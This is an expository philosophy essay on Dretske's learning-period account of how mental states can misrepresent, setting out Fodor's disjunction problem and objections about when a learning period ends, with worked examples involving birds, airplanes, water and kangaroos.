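# Dretske's learning-period account of misrepresentation and the objections to it

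## What problem was the learning period meant to solve?

A theory of mental content tries to explain what makes a mental state about one thing rather than another. When someone believes that the animal on the lawn is a dog, the content of the belief is that the animal is a dog. Since the 1970s, a number of philosophers have tried to explain content in terms of causation. On their view, thoughts about dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them, in some way that the theory has to specify. Fred Dretske gave one of the fullest accounts of this kind in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, which started from the mathematical theory of communication.

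Causal theories of content have persistent trouble explaining mistakes. Somebody who sees a fox at dusk may think it is a dog, and then a fox has caused a thought about dogs. If thoughts were simply about whatever causes them, this one would be about foxes too, and would be no mistake. Dretske proposed that a state gets its content during a learning period, through training under controlled conditions, so that the same state can occur falsely later on. Jerry Fodor replied in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) that the proposal does not work, though he thought something along causal lines was the best hope for a psychology that takes beliefs and desires seriously.

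### Beliefs that can be false

Philosophers distinguish types from tokens. If the word "dog" appears five times on a page, the page contains one word type and five tokens. Likewise, a type of mental state is a kind of internal state, presumably some pattern of neural activity, and a token is one occurrence of it. Misrepresentation occurs when a token's content is false of the thing that caused it.

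*Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske 1983) uses a map to show how misrepresentation can happen. Blue ink on a map means water. If a careless map-maker puts a blue patch over dry land, the patch still means that there is water there, because it is a token of a type with that meaning, so the map is wrong. But blue ink has its meaning because map-makers gave it one, and nobody assigned meanings to patterns of neurons.

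Any theory of belief must allow for this sort of error. Beliefs can be false, so if they are internal representations, as Dretske held, those representations must be able to misrepresent. Everyday explanations of behaviour also depend on the possibility of false belief. Suppose a woman whistles to a fox across a field and holds out a biscuit because she falsely believes that it is a dog. If she could have that belief only when a dog was in front of her, it could not explain why she whistled. Fodor called the question of how false belief is possible "Plato's problem".

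### Explaining content without presupposing it

Saying that a state's content is whatever its owner means by it would allow for false belief without explaining content, since meaning something already requires having states with content. Fodor therefore set a minimum condition on any account of content, called the naturalistic condition. The account should have the form "R represents S if and only if C", where C is stated without semantic words, such as "means", "refers" or "true", or words for states that are themselves about something, such as "believes" or "intends".

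The condition is harder to meet for thoughts than for other meaningful things. A red octagon at a junction gets its meaning, that drivers must stop, from people's agreement. But people must already have thoughts with content to agree on anything, so agreement cannot explain where the content of thoughts comes from.

The condition rests on the view that aboutness is not a basic property of the world. Fodor expected the physicists' final list of basic properties to include things like spin and charge, and he was sure that it would not include aboutness. "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else", he wrote in a passage that Cohen quotes in *Information and Content*. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, finds this too quick and asks why a property must be identical with physical properties, or fixed by them, to be real. His doubt is reasonable, and a reader who shares it may think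 the search unnecessary. Dretske and Fodor, however, both accepted the condition in their dispute. Dretske complained that theorists who begin with fully developed minds merely postpone the philosophical questions.

### Information, which cannot be false

Dretske's raw material was information, which he took to exist in the world whether or not anyone notices it. Tracks in snow carry information about the animals in the wood, and light from a star carries information about its chemistry. His definition is exact. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

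P(s is F | r, k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Suppose a chess player learns that her opponent's knight is not on a particular square. If she already knows that it must be on either that square or one other, the signal also carries the information that it is on the other square, but only for someone who knows what she knows. Dretske regarded k as a minor concession to ordinary talk, and it can be ignored in most of what follows.

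Dretske's stock example is a gas gauge. The gauge carries the information that there is some gas left in the tank only if the probability of this, given its reading, is 1, so a probability of 0.99 is not enough.

Dretske had several reasons for being so strict. The simplest concerns conjunction. If the threshold were 0.9, a signal could give a probability of 0.91 to s's being F and 0.91 to its being G. It would then carry the information that s is F and that s is G, but it might well not carry the information that s is both, because the probability of both can fall below 0.9 (if the two are independent, it is about 0.83).

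Copying raises a similar problem for a threshold below 1. Dretske accepted what he called the xerox principle, that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. If the sound in the hall carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound carries that information too. With a threshold of 0.9, the principle can fail even when each link meets the threshold, since two links at 0.91 can leave less than 0.9 from end to end. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, answered that information does decay as it passes along, as one should expect in the real world. This seems right about actual copying, but it doesn't address Dretske's remaining reason for rejecting such thresholds, the tie between information and knowledge. If someone draws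 a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know from the mixture alone that the ball is red, and Dretske saw no reason to say that anyone has the information that it is red. He also saw no place below 1 to put the threshold that would not be arbitrary.

Dretske's definition also requires the connection between signal and source to be lawful, so that it supports counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened had things been different. A thermometer in one house carries no information about the temperature next door, even if the two houses happen to be equally warm, because it would have shown the same reading had the neighbours' house been colder. One might object that nothing in the world ever reaches a probability of 1, since the spring in a voltmeter could always snap. Dretske replied that any measure of information holds some background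 conditions fixed and ignores the possibility that they fail, much as people call a refrigerator empty without counting the air molecules inside. He called the fixed conditions channel conditions, and he admitted that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic.

On Dretske's definition, a signal carries the information that s is F only if the probability that s is F, given the signal, is 1. If that probability is 1, then s is F, so no signal can carry false information. Dretske welcomed this result, saying that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck.

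In *Meaning* (1957), the British philosopher H. P. Grice had already described a kind of meaning that works the same way. He pointed out that we can't say a patient's spots meant measles but the patient didn't have measles. If he had no measles, the spots did not mean measles. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and another common example is that smoke means fire. The sentence "He has measles" has a different kind of meaning, because it means the same thing whether or not he is ill. Beliefs are like the sentence in that they can be false. So anyone who wants to explain belief in terms of information has to explain how beliefs can be false when information cannot.

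A state's content cannot simply be equated with the information it carries, because that would make misrepresentation impossible. Cummins, in *Covariance III*, reduces Dretske's account to two claims: the content of a state is a privileged part of the information it carries, and a state carries the information that p only if the probability of p, given the state, is 1. Together, these claims imply that every state with a content has a true content.

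### The disjunction problem

Fodor showed in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* what is wrong with trying to explain misrepresentation by what generally causes a state type, instead of what causes each token. On this proposal, a state type D could have the content *dog* because dogs generally cause it, and the occasional token of D with some other cause would be false.

1. Dogs cause tokens of D, and now and then a fox in poor light causes one. Nothing else does.
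2. Given a token of D, the probability that a dog is present is therefore less than 1. So D does not carry the information that a dog is present.
3. Given a token of D, the probability that a dog or a fox is present is 1. So D does carry the information that a dog or a fox is present.
4. If the content of a state is the information it carries, the content of D is "dog or fox".
5. A fox is a dog or a fox. The token that the fox caused is therefore true.

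The mistake has disappeared, and the same reasoning will remove any other. Whatever causes a supposedly false token becomes part of the state's content, so the token comes out true. This is called the disjunction problem because the content becomes an either-or statement, which logicians call a disjunction. Cummins writes in *Covariance II*, his chapter on Fodor, "Misrepresentation is always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content."

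Lowering the required probability below 1 would not explain misrepresentation. Suppose that dogs cause 19 of every 20 tokens of D, foxes cause the rest, and the threshold is 0.9. D then counts as carrying the information that a dog is present even when the animal is a fox. But given D, the probability that a dog is present is 0.95, while the probability that a dog or a fox is present is 1. Fodor pointed out that a theory that bases content on correlation has to favour whatever the state correlates with best, which here is "dog or fox".

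Saying that foxes cause D only unreliably doesn't help either, because Cummins argues that a full enough description of the circumstances, including the distance, light and angle, will specify a situation in which foxes cause D every time. Some errors are also systematic. In a person who always mistakes shrews for mice, shrews always cause the state that is supposed to mean mouse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits Fodor's paper with the best-known version of the problem. It finds the underlying question, which of a state's many causes count towards its content, in a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe, whose causal theory Fodor discussed together with Dretske's. Mistakes are only one source of trouble. A drug or an electrode might trigger D when no animal is present, and a thought about cats can lead to a thought about dogs without any error. *Robustness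 without asymmetry*, a critique of Fodor's own theory of content, denies that there is a single disjunction problem and treats the name as a label for a cluster of related problems that may need separate solutions. The version about error is the one that matters for the learning period.

### Marking off the situations that fix content

Most attempts to solve the problem share a plan, which Boghossian sets out clearly. The theorist describes a special kind of situation in which only the right things can cause the state, and whatever causes it there settles its content. Fodor calls this a type-one situation, though "content-fixing situation" is a plainer name. In all other situations, anything may cause the state without changing its content. Suppose that at close range and in good light, only dogs cause D, so D means dog. If a fox causes D at dusk, D still means dog, and the observer has made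 a mistake.

Theorists have tried several ways of picking out the situations that fix a state's content. Some appeal to normal conditions of perception, others to the functions that natural selection gave to parts of the brain, and Dretske in 1981 appealed to learning. Fodor's later theory, asymmetric dependence, was meant to avoid relying on any such situation. However theorists separate content-fixing situations from the rest, they must do so without semantic terms, and the distinction must give the state the right content and leave room for error in the other situations.

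The ban on semantic terms is the naturalistic condition again. It excludes "the situations in which the observer gets it right", which would otherwise be the perfect description. An appeal to ideal conditions for observing violates the ban less obviously. Cohen notes that which conditions are ideal depends on what one is trying to observe. Looking through a microscope is the only way to find out about a paramecium, but it is no way to find out whether there is an aardvark in the room. The theorist therefore has to know the content before he can state the conditions that are supposed to fix it. Cummins shows that avoiding semantic words is not enough either. A theorist could pick an occasion O on which a cat did cause the right state, call the mechanism at work M, and say that the state means cat because M would respond in the same way to a cat in circumstances like O. This contains no semantic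 words, but it explains nothing, because it only points to a case of successful representation and appeals to others like it.

For D to mean dog, its content must include dogs and exclude everything else that could cause D. If the content-fixing situations are defined too loosely, they will include some in which foxes cause D. Defining them too strictly creates a different problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also traces to Fodor. If only dogs in good light at close range cause D in those situations, the theorist must explain why D means dog and not dog-in-good-light-at-close-range. The theorist must also explain why D means dog and not some cause between the dog and the brain, such as the image on the retina, since every dog that causes D by way of the eyes does so through some such image.

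D can misrepresent only if it keeps its content when it occurs outside the favoured situations. Fodor illustrated this difficulty with Stampe's example of tree rings. In normal weather a tree adds one ring a year, so suppose that the number of rings represents its age. Now suppose that wood-boring insects leave marks just like rings. The account of normal weather implies only that the marks would have represented the age correctly if things had been normal. It doesn't show that they now misrepresent the age, since they might just as well accurately represent the insects' work. Similarly, a theorist who has shown that D means dog in daylight must still give a reason for thinking that it means dog at dusk, when "dog or fox" would fit the facts at least as well.

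The requirements are hard to meet together. To get the right content, the theorist must exclude every situation in which something else might be mistaken for a dog. The obvious way to describe those situations is as the ones in which people make mistakes about dogs, but the naturalistic condition forbids that description. The plan also implies that a belief formed in the chosen circumstances cannot be false, because the causes of a state in those circumstances determine what it means. Fodor thought no naturalist could avoid this consequence, and he was prepared to accept it. Philosophers still dispute whether such circumstances exist and whether anyone can describe them in naturalistic terms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no commonly agreed way of doing so. In 1981, Dretske suggested looking for them in the period when a pupil is still acquiring the concept.

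## How was learning supposed to make error possible?

Dretske developed his answer across the third part of *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* and gave a shorter version in the Précis two years later. Roughly, he thought that teaching somebody a concept builds a brain state that responds to one kind of information, such as the information that something is a bird. The training gives the state type its content. If an airplane later triggers a token of that type, the token still has the content "bird", so it is false.

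### Seeing a thing and recognising it

The account starts with perception. A person can see a duck without recognising it as a duck, for example if it is far away in poor light. She sees the duck because it is the thing her eyes are getting information about, but she doesn't get the information that it is a duck. A young child, by contrast, may often get all the information she needs but not yet be able to use it.

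In *Sensation and Perception*, the sixth chapter of his book, Dretske (1981) describes a child learning to recognise daffodils. With her keen eyesight, she may already get more information from the flower than her short-sighted teacher does. Yet the teacher knows that it is a daffodil, while the child knows at most that it is some sort of flower. Dretske thought a magnifying glass wouldn't help her, because she had to change how she coded the information she was already getting.

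Dretske drew on psychology to argue that people take in more than they can use. In experiments that Sperling published in 1960, people saw an array of nine or more letters for a twentieth of a second and could name only three or four. But a marker that appeared 150 milliseconds after the letters had gone affected which ones they could name, so information about most of the letters must still have been available then. Similarly, a person who glances at a playground with 27 children may see them all, but she won't believe that there are 27 unless she counts. Sperling's subjects already knew the alphabet, so his results bear on how much of an experience people can use at once, but they don't settle how anyone acquires a new concept.

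Dretske used the terms "analog" and "digital" to describe the difference between experience and belief. Engineers usually call a device analog if it varies continuously, like the pointer on a speedometer, and digital if it has separate states, like a warning light that is either on or off. Dretske defined the terms differently. In his sense, a signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if and only if it carries no other information about s, apart from what is nested in s's being F. (The information that a figure is a rectangle is nested in the information that it is a square, since any signal that carries the second also carries the first.) If the signal carries more specific information about s, it carries the information that s is F in analog form.

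A person who says "The cup has coffee in it" conveys this information in digital form, because she says nothing more specific about the cup. A photograph carries the same information in analog form, because it can't show that there is coffee in the cup without also showing roughly how much there is and the cup's size and colour. Dretske compared sensory experience to the photograph and belief to the sentence. His point was that experience is always more specific than the belief it produces, not that there are pictures in the head.

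### Classifying by throwing information away

Dretske illustrated the step from experience to belief with a simple device connected to a car's speedometer. It plays one of four tones to tell novice drivers when to change gear. The lowest tone plays from 0 to 14 miles an hour, the next from 15 to 24, the third from 25 to 49 and the highest from 50 to 99. The driver therefore hears the same tone at 32 miles an hour as at 43.

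If all 100 speeds are equally likely, the speedometer's reading carries about 6.6 bits of information, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. The third tone narrows the speed down to 25 of the 100, so it carries only 2 bits. Someone who hears the tone but can't see the pointer can't tell 43 from 32. But this loss makes the device sort speeds into classes, because different speeds now have the same effect. Dretske called this process of taking one piece of information out of a more specific signal and discarding the rest digitalization.

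Dretske thought that nothing counts as recognition until information has been lost. If a computer stores a picture of the letter A and sounds a buzzer only when its input matches the picture exactly, the buzzer carries as much information as the input did, in another physical form. To recognise the letter A, a machine must respond in the same way to As of many sizes, typefaces and orientations, and so it must lose the information about those differences.

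The tone device does lose information, but Dretske didn't credit it with beliefs, partly because it can't learn. The speedometer registers the fact that the car is going between 30 and 35 miles an hour, yet no amount of driving will get the device to play a special tone for those speeds. Animals can change what they extract from their experience, within limits. Klüver trained monkeys to respond to the larger of two rectangles, and they went on choosing the larger one when he altered the sizes. Chimpanzees can learn to pick the middle one of three rectangles, but monkeys find this extremely difficult. Dretske asks us to suppose that monkeys can't do it at all. They can still see that A is larger than B and that B is larger than C, so their experience contains the information that B is the middle one. But they have no state that responds to that information on its own, so on his view they can't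 believe it.

### What happens in the lessons

In the Précis, Dretske describes how a child acquires the concept of a bird. A teacher shows her birds and things that are not birds, and gives her feedback on her answers. Birds come in many colours and shapes, and the child sees them from different angles, perching, flying and feeding, so she has to learn to respond to all these experiences in the same way. Once she can reliably tell birds from other animals, the lessons have produced a type of brain state, B, that responds consistently to the information that something is a bird.

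The examples that are not birds matter because a child who would call any animal a "bird" would get every answer right if the teacher pointed only at birds. Once the examples include squirrels and bats, and the teacher corrects her, she can succeed only by responding to something that birds have and the other animals lack.

Dretske didn't try to explain how the brain manages this, which he called "as far as I am concerned, a miracle", but he thought the facts about children's development could prove him wrong. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, quotes the preface to the 1981 book, where Dretske admits he doesn't know some of the relevant research in developmental psychology and says he is prepared to see parts of the analysis "condemned as factually inadequate". He also limited this account of learning to elementary concepts that people acquire from examples. It is easy to see how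 a child might learn "bird" or "daffodil" this way, but much harder to see how she might learn "tomorrow".

The signals that reach the pupil during the lessons must also be strong enough to carry the required information. In a passage of the book that Fodor quotes, Dretske says that "special care is taken" during learning to ensure this. A pupil can't become sensitive to information that never reaches her. If the lessons took place at dusk, with the birds so far away that they looked just like airplanes, the light reaching her would carry the information that something was up there, but not that it was a bird. No state in her brain could then come to respond to the missing information.

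Dretske's remarks about identical twins illustrate how demanding this is. Someone who watches Jimmy come through the door doesn't get the information that it is Jimmy if his twin brother Johnny is a relevant possibility, even if Johnny hardly ever comes home so early. Likewise, the teacher has to show the child birds close enough, and in good enough light, for their appearance to rule out the alternatives. Distant shapes aren't enough, even if they are birds nearly every time. Since this is a condition on the probability of there being a bird, given the light that reaches the child, Dretske could state it without semantic words, as the naturalistic condition requires.

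Even when the lessons go well, B carries many pieces of information. If it carries the information that something is a bird, it also carries the information nested in that, such as that the thing is an animal and that it is a bird or an airplane. Dretske used digitalization to choose which piece is B's content. In Cummins's formulation, a state's content is the piece of its information that is nested in no other. So if the most specific information B carries about an object is that it is a bird, its content is "bird".

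### The map and the airplane

This explains how a state could come to carry information, but information can't be false. B can be mistaken only if it keeps its content when the information is missing. The map Dretske described was meant to show how B could do this.

On a map, a patch of blue ink misplaced on dry land still means water because ink of that type has the job of carrying information about water, even though this patch fails to do it. Dretske calls this job an "information-carrying role".

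Dretske proposed that patterns of neurons acquire roles of this kind during learning. The comparison with maps shows that if a state type has a role, error is possible, because its tokens can fail to perform that role. But it doesn't show that learning confers a role. Map-makers can decide that blue will stand for water and not for ice or wet sand. No one makes such a decision about B, so the lessons have to fix its role precisely enough to exclude everything that isn't a bird.

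If the lessons do manage this, later mistakes are easy to describe. After learning the concept, the child sees an airplane and says "bird". The airplane has triggered a token of B. The light from it could not have carried the information that there was a bird in the sky, since there was no bird. But B developed to encode the information that something is a bird, so this token represents the airplane as a bird. In the words of the 1981 book, it is "a token of a structure with a false content".

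On this account, B gets its meaning from the information that shaped it during the lessons, and what the child does afterwards makes no difference to that meaning. Dretske contrasted his view with theories on which a belief's content depends largely on the behaviour it produces. If the child runs indoors to fetch crumbs for the airplane, her behaviour is good evidence that she takes it for a bird, but it doesn't give B the content "bird", which B already had.

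### Counting the tokens

To see what the learning period adds, suppose that B occurs 100 times during the lessons and that birds cause every occurrence. (A real child would make some mistakes during the lessons, but leaving them out for now keeps the example simple.) After the lessons, B occurs another 100 times. Birds cause 95 of these occurrences, and airplanes cause the other 5.

Over the child's whole life so far, birds have caused 195 of the 200 tokens of B, so the probability that a bird is present given a token of B is 0.975. Because that is less than 1, B doesn't carry the information that a bird is present. The probability that a bird or an airplane is present is 1. If all 200 tokens count towards the content, B means "bird or airplane" and the child has never made a mistake, which is the disjunction problem again.

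If only the 100 tokens in the lessons count, the probability that a bird is present is 1, and the content of B is "bird". The five airplanes appear after the lessons, so they don't affect B's content, and the tokens they cause are false.

| Tokens that count | Birds | Airplanes | Probability of a bird, given B | Content of B | False tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons only | 100 | 0 | 1 | "bird" | 5, all after the lessons |
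| Whole life | 195 | 5 | 0.975 | "bird or airplane" | None |

If only the lessons count, B carries the information that a bird is present. It also carries the information that a bird or an airplane is present, since that too has a probability of 1 during the lessons. Digitalization then selects "bird" because it is the more specific of the two. Without the learning period, digitalization would not help, because over the whole life B does not carry the information that a bird is present.

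These figures only stand in for Dretske's probabilities, which come from lawful connections. A child who said "bird" at random could be right 100 times out of 100 by luck, but B would still not carry the information that a bird is present. The score matters only as evidence that the lessons have made B depend on birds.

Dretske accepted that a belief can have a content without being a reliable sign that the content is true, so B can keep the content "bird" even after it stops carrying the information that a bird is present. He describes a gullible man who will believe nearly anything he hears, for instance that there are three elephants in someone's backyard. His belief is no guide to whether the elephants are there. But if he goes into the yard and sees them, he knows that they are there, because this time the information that there are elephants has caused his belief. Likewise, a child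 who sometimes mistakes airplanes for birds could still know that a robin landing on the windowsill in front of her is a bird. On this account, a belief gets its content from the learning period, but whether it is also knowledge depends on what caused the particular token.

### Lessons with too few kinds of example

Teachers can show only a small sample of cases, and one might expect a narrow sample to produce a narrow concept. Suppose every bird in the child's lessons was a robin. If we simply count cases, the probability that a robin was present, given B, was also 1 in those lessons. Because "robin" is more specific than "bird", digitalization would seem to favour it.

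Requiring a lawful connection blocks this result. Dretske considers a neural state that depends on an object being spherical, in a place where every sphere happens to be plastic. If no law connects the two properties, the state can carry the information that something is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic. A child who learned only from robins may have learned to respond to features that all birds share, such as feathers and a beak. If so, a sparrow would also have set off B, and B never carried the information that anything was a robin.

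Fodor reports another case from Dretske's paper *The Epistemology of Belief*. It involves XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes exactly like water but has a different chemical make-up. Somebody lives on a planet that has both ordinary water, H2O, and XYZ, but every sample from which she learns the word "water" happens to be XYZ. Dretske says that when she believes something is water, she believes that it is either H2O or XYZ. She would have applied the word to H2O just as readily if her lessons had included any. So she is right if she later calls a glass of H2O "water".

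This verdict fits the paper's general claim that a system can't represent anything as Q if it can't process the information that something is Q, at least when the concept is simple and learned from examples. This pupil can't get the information about which of the two liquids is in front of her, so she can't have a concept that applies to only one of them.

This is a sensible view of a pupil who can't tell two liquids apart, but it affects the rest of the proposal. H2O is part of the content of her state even though it never appeared in her lessons, because it would have caused that state if it had. The airplane never appeared in the child's lessons either, and Fodor's main objection starts from this similarity.

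### Why "water" does not mean "contains oxygen"

Many birds are not robins, but some properties are linked by law, and these give the proposal more trouble. Dretske raised the problem himself, with the example of a child learning the word "water". All water contains oxygen by law, so every signal that carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen. The child's correct answers in the lessons would have been the same if she had been learning to detect oxygen. This raises the question of why her new state should mean "water" rather than "contains oxygen".

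Digitalization alone doesn't settle the content of the child's state. The information that something contains oxygen is nested in the information that it is water, so "water" is the more specific content. But the state can have that content only if it carries the information that something is water. If the lessons had made her sensitive only to oxygen, air would also trigger the state, and "contains oxygen" might be the most specific information it carried.

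Dretske's answer was to test the child on things that contain oxygen but aren't water, such as rust and air. If she doesn't call them "water", the lessons have not made her sensitive to the presence of oxygen, even though everything her teacher rewarded her for calling "water" contained oxygen.

The test rests on a view about what it means for information to cause something. In Dretske's example, a friend has arranged to knock three times quickly, pause, and knock three times quickly again. You hear the knocks and believe that your friend has arrived. The same knocks frighten away a fly. The pattern of knocks carries the information about your friend and also produces your belief, so Dretske says that the information caused the belief. The fly would have left after any knocking of about the same loudness, so the information didn't cause its departure. To find out what a child has learned,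 one similarly has to ask which properties of the signal produce her answer. She might respond to the way water looks and pours, which rust doesn't share. Those properties carry the information that the stuff is water, and in Dretske's view, her response to them determines which concept she has acquired.

The test can separate water from oxygen because some things contain oxygen but are not water. No such test could show whether a child's state means "water" or "H2O", since every sample of one is a sample of the other. Dretske acknowledged the general difficulty in the Précis. When a law ties two properties together in the right way, no signal carries information about one without the other, yet a person can believe that something has the first property without believing it has the second. In this respect, content that comes from information is coarser than the content of beliefs.

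The answer about rust also relies on more than what happened in the lessons. The child's teacher may never have shown her any rust, or said anything about air. When Dretske says that she has not learned to detect oxygen, he is making a counterfactual claim about how she would respond to samples that were not part of her training. Testing her would provide evidence for the claim, but the claim would be true or false even if no one tested her. Testing people on new samples seems a reasonable way to find out what they have learned, and teachers do it whenever they set an exam with unfamiliar questions. But relying on the counterfactual means that the lessons alone don't fix the content, and that the pupil's dispositions, the ways she would respond if things were different, have to fix some of it.

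Those dispositions change as the child grows up. Dretske allowed that successful training might give her only an approximate concept of water, which she would refine "as time goes by" into something closer to the adult one. A four-year-old might well call vinegar "water" and stop doing so a year later. Whether she had made a mistake, or her word covered vinegar at the time, depends on whether she had finished learning it.

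## When does the learning period end, and what if there was none?

On Dretske's account, a four-year-old who calls vinegar "water" has made a mistake only if she has already finished learning what water is. The account therefore needs the learning period to end, because a state can be false only if something causes it after that point. Fodor argued in 1984 that no moment marks the change from a learner's use of a symbol being "merely shaped" to her using it "in earnest".

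Fodor spent only a couple of sentences on the missing boundary between the learning period and what follows. He added a complaint about states that nobody learned, then called both points "mere limbering up" for his main objection, which concerns cases that never came up during learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the missing boundary among the most familiar objections to the account but calls it relatively technical. That seems to underrate it, because where the boundary falls can decide whether a thought is true or false.

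### Why the date matters

Suppose the child in the bird lessons sees an airplane at lesson 40 and says "bird", and nobody corrects her. At lesson 60 she sees another airplane and says "bird" again. For simplicity, assume that B occurs once in each lesson and that birds cause all the other tokens.

If the learning period ended at lesson 30, only birds had caused B by then, so B means "bird" and she was wrong about both airplanes. If it ended at lesson 50, the airplane at lesson 40 also counts among the causes of B. Birds caused 49 of the 50 tokens, so the probability of a bird, given B, is 0.98, while the probability of a bird or an airplane is 1. B therefore means "bird or airplane", and her thought at lesson 60 is true.

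The child, her brain and the airplane are the same in both versions, and only the end of the learning period differs. If the facts about her don't determine when that period ended, they don't determine whether she was wrong either. Fodor pointed out that the difference between truth and falsity is "precisely what's at issue".

Dretske's strict definition of information makes the problem worse, since a single uncorrected airplane is enough to lower the probability below 1. (As before, the count only stands in for a lawful connection, so assume that airplanes at that distance reliably set off B at lesson 40.)

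Even a single uncorrected mistake seems to have some influence on what a learner's state means. Cash, in *The Problem of Misrepresentation Meets Connectionist Representations*, describes a woman called Diedre who has learned to recognise kangaroos. If she had also met a wallaby, taken it for a kangaroo and gone uncorrected, Cash thinks it would be quite acceptable to say that her state means "either a kangaroo or a wallaby". The same verdict follows for the bird pupil if her lessons ended at lesson 50, and it is hard to accept only if she had already finished learning by lesson 40.

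### Could the end be vague?

A defender might answer that many useful distinctions have no sharp boundary. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. Similarly, even if no single moment marks the end of learning, a child in her first week of lessons is clearly still learning, and an adult who has been identifying birds for forty years has clearly learned.

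This reply works as long as only birds set off B in the lessons where it is unclear whether learning has ended, because B then means "bird" wherever the line falls. But suppose the child was clearly still learning at lesson 30 and had clearly finished by lesson 50, and an airplane set off B at lesson 40, which is borderline. Then there is no fact about whether that token counts as part of the learning period, and so no fact about whether B means "bird" or "bird or airplane". If another airplane sets off B at lesson 60, or when she is thirty, her thought is neither definitely true nor definitely false.

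In the bird case, one borderline event makes every later airplane borderline too, however long after the lessons it appears. Vagueness about baldness doesn't spread this way, since a man with no hair is bald whatever we decide about his neighbour with a few strands. We should also expect borderline events during the doubtful stretch, because a child who has nearly learned to pick out birds still gets some cases wrong.

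Fodor allowed that idealization might help, though he doubted that it could define the end of the learning period rigorously enough. Scientists often idealize. For example, the law of the simple pendulum, T = 2π√(l/g), gives the time T of one full swing from the pendulum's length l and the strength of gravity g, ignoring friction and air resistance. Cummins, who uses the example in another context, explains that this is harmless because friction doesn't alter length or gravity, so a physicist can start from the law and add the effects of friction afterwards.

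Pretending that learning ends at one instant is different, because the result depends on which instant we choose. If it is lesson 30, the idealized child has the concept of a bird, and if it is lesson 50, she has the concept of a bird or an airplane. So there is no one thing that B would have meant if the lessons had ended cleanly, whereas there is one way the pendulum would swing without friction. Dretske could call the choice of instant partly pragmatic, as he did the choice of which channel conditions to hold fixed. But then the truth of the child's belief would depend on the interests of whoever describes her, and the naturalistic condition rules out explaining content by anyone's interests.

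### Events that might end the lessons

Perhaps the learning period ends when the child learns to recognize birds, as Dretske's wording suggests. In the passage that Fodor quotes, misrepresentation becomes possible "once the subject has articulated a structure that is selectively sensitive" to the relevant information. This criterion uses no semantic terms, and it isn't arbitrary, since the lessons are meant to give the child the ability to tell birds from other things.

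But B is selectively sensitive to something at every stage. Perhaps at lesson 10 it responds to anything that flies, at lesson 40 to birds and airplanes, and at lesson 60 to birds alone. To say that the learner succeeded at lesson 60 and not at lesson 40, we must already know that B was supposed to respond to birds. The teacher knows this, but appealing to what the teacher has in mind would violate the naturalistic condition.

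Cummins also found no way to pick out the learning situation without circularity. Animals and people seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. He could see no solution except to stipulate that a situation counts as learning only if the learner ends up with a perfect indicator, a state that occurs only when the thing is there. The stipulation is clear enough, but he saw no reason to think any real learning meets it.

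Another suggestion is that learning ends when feedback ends. A psychologist can describe the feedback as rewards, avoiding the semantic-sounding word "correction", and can record the last trial on which a monkey received one. That gives learning an exact end date, much as freezing the weights does for an AI model. Outside the laboratory there is rarely a last trial, because parents, friends and books go on correcting people for decades. People also notice their own mistakes, as when the "bird" ignores the crumbs.

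Using feedback to date the end of learning would often be arbitrary as well. Suppose two girls can pick out birds equally well by lesson 30. One teacher stops there. The other keeps praising her pupil until lesson 50 without teaching her anything more, and doesn't notice when the girl calls an airplane a bird at lesson 40. From lesson 30 on, both girls respond to the same things in the same way. Yet if feedback sets the date, the first has the concept of a bird and the second has the concept of a bird or an airplane. It is hard to see why twenty lessons of unnecessary praise should make that difference.

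Ending the learning period when the learner's response becomes stable looks more promising, because stability depends only on the learner. The difference between a changing habit and a settled one is real and can be described without semantic terms. But people can settle into bad habits. In Cummins's example, someone always mistakes shrews for mice, so his response is stable. If stability ends the learning period, his state means "mouse or shrew" and he has never been wrong.

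A child's use of "bird" might stay the same between the ages of three and four, then change when she starts school at five. We couldn't tell from that year alone whether she had finished learning. On Dretske's account, what she thought at three and a half would depend partly on what happened to her at five.

Stability also has trouble explaining later mistakes. Suppose the child's response has settled, and then an airplane sets off B. If her settled habit already included responding to such airplanes, they belong to B's content and she isn't wrong. If it didn't, her response has just changed, so it hadn't settled. A defender could attribute an occasional error to random noise in her brain, but most mistakes aren't random, and a similar airplane would probably set off B again tomorrow. The remaining option is to say that the habit covered airplanes all along but she saw none during the lessons,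 which leads to Fodor's main objection, about untested cases.

### Learning that goes on

Any fixed end to the learning period also fits badly with Dretske's view that a child starts with an approximate concept and refines it as she grows. If refining a concept counts as learning it, learning may last a lifetime, a possibility the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "lifelong learning". This would undermine Dretske's account by bringing back the disjunction problem.

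An example from Cash helps to explain why there is no natural last lesson. Diedre sees kangaroos in many places and kinds of light, and the only other animals her teacher shows her are walruses. She learns to tell the two apart without error, but she may only have learned to respond to animals that hop on their back legs. If so, Cash says, frogs and grasshoppers correctly trigger the state she acquired. Cash uses the case to argue that contents are more like descriptions than lists of alternatives. The case also suggests that each new kind of animal could become another lesson. If someone later showed Diedre a frog and told her that it wasn't a kangaroo, she would narrow her concept, and there is always another kind of animal she hasn't met.

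Dretske might accept this and say that learning comes in episodes. Each correction would open a new learning period, and the state's content would be fixed between episodes. This allows some error, since an airplane could fool the child between two episodes. But it would count many ordinary mistakes as true. Suppose a woman has written "swallow" in her notebook for years whenever she saw a swift, and a friend then teaches her the difference. She would say she had been getting them wrong. But if the friend's lesson opened a new learning period, her old state covered both birds, and her earlier thoughts that these birds were swallows were all true.

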